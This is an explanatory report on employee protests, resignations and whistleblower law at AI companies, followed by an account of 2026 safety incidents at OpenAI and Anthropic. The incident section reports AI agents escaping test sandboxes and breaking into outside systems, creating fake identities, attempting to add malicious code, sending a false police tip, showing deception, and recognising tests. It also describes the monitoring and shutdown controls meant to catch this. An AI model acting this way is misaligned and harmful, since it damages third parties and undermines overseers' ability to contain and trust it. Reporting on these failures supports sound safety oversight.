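On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered another review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

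The Guardian's report explains the timing of Microsoft's action better than the protests do. Microsoft had resisted its staff for a year but acted seven weeks after the report, and Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. Employees also occupied Smith's office in August, so pressure from inside was growing too. Employees may have had more influence as sources than as protesters, since the journalists relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents.

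Microsoft's concession was partial, since it kept its other work for the Israeli military and, according to The Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft could make the change without breaking a promise to its customer because its own terms of service forbade mass surveillance.

### The letters of 2026

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, employees of two rivals took its side. The Decoder reported that nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google had signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 signatures by 10 March.

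Altman seemed to agree with them. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) described his position on 27 February, but Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reports that he was already negotiating OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon, which he announced that night. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement. Customers left too, and OpenAI amended the terms within days.

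At Google, Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and about 250 colleagues signed it. Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and in March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body and sent it to Hassabis. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never learned what they thought of it.

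The protests briefly made the Pentagon less keen on Google. In March The New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on a company that had dropped Maven and whose researchers had just signed the brief. Staff whose managers ignore them can therefore still affect a contract by making the customer doubt that the company will stick to it.

In late April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quoted their concern that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Google signed the contract anyway, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The contract allows any lawful use. It also says the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts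 told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon, and one of them, Charlie Bullock, said Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

Staff at both companies protested, but only OpenAI is known to have amended its terms. OpenAI had also lost ChatGPT users. Google's agreement attracted much less attention, and one DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard of it. This suggests that the staff letters were not enough without pressure from customers. But Google signed two months later, after the Pentagon had shown what it would do to a company that refused, so conceding to its staff was also riskier.

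Dean left in August, at about the same time as several other prominent researchers, according to Fortune (2026). Turner welcomed his departure but found no public evidence that the Pentagon contract had caused it. Nobody outside Google knows whether Dean had threatened to leave before it signed. If he had not, Google never had to weigh losing its chief scientist against the contract. After someone resigns, the company can no longer keep them by giving in, so the resignation puts pressure on it only if others might follow.

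#### What DeepMind staff have won since

Resignations continued in June, when a Google director quit (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left the same month. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews, quotes his view that Google seemed unable to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Google replied that it reviews such contracts consistently and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

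Google kept the contract, but it has begun to lift its ban on staff criticising the company. Liguori made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that imposes this ban for life, and her former colleagues petitioned against it. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google is removing the clause from new contracts and says it will not enforce the old ones against people who leave. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), published by a pro-labour agency, reports that by December Google was also considering amending the old contracts. Until it does, staff who signed them have only Google's word that they can speak freely. Google could make this concession without losing a customer, as OpenAI could in 2024.

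DeepMind's British employees are also trying to unionise so that they can put lasting pressure on Google. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reported that they asked Google in May to recognise two unions, and that the Communication Workers Union said the employees wanted to stop Israel and the US military from using Google's AI. After talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that about 1,000 people would qualify. Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200 and expects a vote soon.

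A union would help researchers act together, and a strike would let them withdraw their work without giving up their jobs. But a union might not get them a say over military contracts. DeepMind argues that they could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports this, since a union that wins recognition through a government body has an automatic right to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. Bargaining over anything else would depend on Google's agreement or on how much it feared a strike.

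### Resigning or staying

Other researchers have resigned over the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not make decisions about such risks alone. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

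Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied to Coxon the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at the company. Senior employees rarely agree so openly with a colleague who has just quit in protest.

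Neither company has announced a change that it attributes to these resignations. OpenAI began its two training pauses before Robinson's departure became public. Coxon's demand also fails the fourth condition, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a competitor. His resignation drew much attention to the danger, and that attention could matter more to legislators than to his former managers.

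On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If enough people followed his advice, the companies would lose skills they could not quickly replace. They would also find it harder to reassure the public by pointing to the safety researchers they employ.

One argument for staying is that if the most cautious employees leave, less cautious ones may fill their jobs, and the company may train the same model with worse tests. Outsiders also learn about many dangers only because someone inside looked for them. Leike's resignation shows the harm leaving can do, since OpenAI then broke up the team he had led. The railway Hirschman described lost its most demanding customers in much the same way.

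Hassabis has defended staying on different grounds. He once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board and failed. According to Turner, Hassabis came to think that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that taking part in Google's decisions was worth more. Turner replies that the people who took part in those decisions obtained no binding limits in the Pentagon contract. He also thinks that people who sign a pledge and then stay after such a contract teach everyone that their next pledge means nothing.

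Turner's objection is strong for that contract, but he acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so insiders sometimes succeed. Anthropic, which refused to remove its limits for the Pentagon, was also led and staffed by people who had chosen to stay in the industry for the sake of safety. How much good someone does by staying depends on the job. A researcher who can delay a dangerous release has more reason to stay than one who only makes the models more capable. Even then, managers will take the researcher more seriously if they believe some decisions would make him or her leave.

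### Departures from xAI

By mid-February 2026, half of xAI's 12 founders had left, including two within days of each other that month. Musk said reorganising the company had meant parting with some people. CNN reported that members of xAI's small safety team had also left shortly before the Grok image scandal, and that Musk was unhappy about restrictions on the chatbot.

There is no sign that these departures made Grok safer. The founders left at different times and for different reasons, including illness and new companies. They made no joint demand, so Musk had nothing to concede even if he had wanted to keep them. Departures can also suit an owner who dislikes safeguards, because fewer people remain to argue for safeguards. xAI's staff did not publicly revolt before the January limits on Grok.

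Musk had already shown at Twitter that he would accept losing much of his staff. After the mass dismissals of 2022, he told the remaining employees to commit to long hours at high intensity or leave. Hundreds left, and the service kept running. Training a frontier model probably depends more on a few experts than running a social network does, so a joint threat by xAI's best researchers might still sway him, though no one has tried it in public. Now that xAI is part of SpaceX, however, losing Grok's engineers would hurt Musk's company less than it would have hurt xAI alone.

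### Whistleblower protection in California

Many employees want to report a danger without giving up their jobs. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026, protects some of them. A company may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
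- a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risks

The company also cannot use a contract to prevent such a report, so an employee who has promised never to criticise the company can still go to the attorney general. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors at least every quarter.

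The law is too narrow to cover most of the year's disputes. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably exclude a researcher like Coxon, who trained models. It does not protect speaking to a journalist or posting on X. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An xAI engineer who reported that Grok was undressing people would have to rely on other laws, such as California's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct to the authorities.

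SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Those are the risks that worried the Google employees who objected to the Pentagon contract, and the objectors in London would be unlikely to benefit from a California employment law anyway. The law makes it safer for a safety tester in San Francisco to report a danger, but even then it does not require the company to fix the problem.

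## Safety failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed many of their most embarrassing safety failures. During tests, training and internal use, their AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) broke into other organisations' computers, submitted forms on real websites and reached parts of the internet that should have been closed to them.

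The Grok scandal unfolded in public, and xAI changed its product after the outcry began. In several of the cases below, the company already knew about the problem and had started to change something before the news came out.

| Failure | When it happened | When someone found it | When the public learned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | July | OpenAI began its response on 5 July | By 10 August, with a full report on 26 August | Limits on research, then a two-week pause in some training |
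| Claude enters outside systems during security tests | One case in January, three others by July | July, and August for the January case | 30 July and 9 September | Automatic blocking of attempts to escape a test |
| Claude misbehaves in a British government test | July | 28 July, by the testers | 4 August | The testers stopped allowing internet access as standard |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | July | Within about two months | October | No live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations |
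| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | 25 September | A pause until 1 October, and new network controls |
| GPT-6.1 Astra falls short in OpenAI's tests | By late September | By late September | 28 September | OpenAI shelved the release |

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

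According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The public learned of that pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

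By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level, and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

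On 20 September, after OpenAI had introduced new safeguards in August, a model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the task. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a procedure in August that requires staff to pause the work immediately if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Staff seem to have missed that limit by about two hours. The August safeguards therefore worked only in part, since the monitoring caught a failure that the network controls should have prevented.

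OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had also acted unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. ChatGPT kept running throughout. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one with more safeguards.

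### A shelved model and new release rules

Three days after that announcement, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. On 1 September OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model, so the improvement evidently did not carry over to the next version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

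On 18 November OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions and can halt a release under the 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. The rules give nobody outside OpenAI a vote.

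OpenAI also wants its developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI has not promised that its documents will meet that standard.

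Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, reviewed how OpenAI monitored its own agents, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring.

### Anthropic's tests on real systems

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did).

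That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company noticed the gap in August, while gathering records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. According to 千龙网, two of the affected companies had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

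In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described a new tool that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The tool blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

One failure was discovered by an outside body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the government and tests powerful models for dangerous abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safety filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

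Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to add malicious code to a public software project. The institute said no harm resulted, but Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. Their output also identified the scenario as a test more often, so they might behave worse when a scenario does not look like a test.

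The last disclosure, on 9 October, concerned ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and got around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

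Anthropic did not name the organisations, but Fortune reported that one was the Philadelphia police. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harm seems to have been small, but the delay was serious because a company cannot fix a failure it has not noticed. OpenAI's system took 15 minutes to detect the September failure, while Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion.

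### Why the companies acted

Alarm among OpenAI's own engineers best explains how its pauses began. OpenAI says it restricted research immediately after the July break-in and began the September pause five days before the public knew of any failure. Both pauses interrupted some of its most valuable work. The simple model of costs and losses includes only what outsiders might do to a company, but these failures also threatened OpenAI directly, because an AI model that breaks into its systems is a problem for the company even if nobody else hears of it.

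Still, executives could expect the news to come out. Hugging Face was a victim with no duty to keep quiet, and by September legislators and journalists were watching for another incident. OpenAI may have paused partly to have something reassuring to announce.

Fear of regulation probably influenced the written rules more than the pauses. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* linked the August announcement to Senator Bernie Sanders's threat of action in the Senate, but OpenAI had already restricted its research in July. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory safety requirements. A company that expects a law has reason to show that it already does much of what the law might require, and to want its rivals bound by the same requirements.

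The prominent resignations began in September, too late for staff pressure to explain the summer pause, but that pressure may have affected what OpenAI considered next. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting, held after resignations and warnings from former researchers, at which Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies. No joint pause is publicly known to have followed.

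There is little sign that customers were leaving. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training can free computers for customers, which would offset some of what a company loses by pausing. But this shortage could only have mattered in September, because OpenAI had not yet released Astra when it paused training in the summer.

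Customers' trust could matter in the longer run, because businesses let agents work inside their own systems. An agent that ignores limits is a worse product as well as a danger to others. The flaws in the face-analysis systems that improved after an audit named their makers also made those systems both worse products and a danger to others. Astra's monitoring sometimes stops legitimate work by mistake, and OpenAI accepted some annoyance to customers for the sake of safety.

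Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue a company that hides a known problem from them, which may help explain why Anthropic disclosed its website incidents in the weeks before its November offering. The share sales are a weaker explanation for the pauses, because investors also dislike delays and higher costs.

Anthropic faced much the same pressures in August and did not announce a similar pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. This suggests that each company's own view of the risk affected its response. But the difference between the companies may be smaller than it looked at the time, since 千龙网 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused some non-essential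 training.

### What outsiders can check

Much of the evidence for these changes comes from the companies themselves, because hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether it has stopped training a model. By contrast, anyone could test whether Grok still undressed people in images.

| Change | What outsiders can check | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Very little | What stopped, and for how long |
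| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI did not release it | The test results and the reason |
| OpenAI's release reviews | Published test reports, and how released models behave | How strict the reviews are, and whether managers can overrule them |
| Offline training and the 35-second stop | Only what OpenAI lets outside reviewers examine | That both work during every training run |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access | Whether websites report new incidents | That it covers every internal evaluation |

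Outside reviewers can fill some of these gaps. METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI says that third parties test its most capable models before release. A company can usually refuse the access these checks require. Website owners and independent researchers sometimes see a failure from outside the company. KQED reports that Transluce, an AI evaluation group, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

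OpenAI's disclosures may become more regular, since it now says it investigates every failure of its safeguards and publishes the results where possible and appropriate. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group decides when staff disagree.

### Whether the changes are enough

OpenAI says that its stricter requirements slow its releases, and it has described "great cost and delays" to its research. These claims are plausible. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and the company gave up an October release. But the delays were short. The largest training run restarted ten days after OpenAI announced that it was on hold. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated critical for hacking, was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the company first raised the possibility of that rating. OpenAI released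 GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved that model's predecessor.

Axios observed in August that neither company was stopping. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (Moveable Feed, 2026) treats the shelved model as a test of governance, and raises the objection that OpenAI acted only after its own researchers warned of the problem. Tests are meant to catch faults before release, so that objection is stronger for the July break-in, when the model had already harmed someone else. Bengio and Coxon object more fundamentally that the companies keep building more capable models before anyone knows how to control them, and better reviews would not answer that objection.

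*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that every developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass agreed levels of ability. Developers would then share the burden of caution, and a pause might be easier to keep. The proposal does not specify where the first level should be or how a company would pass the check.
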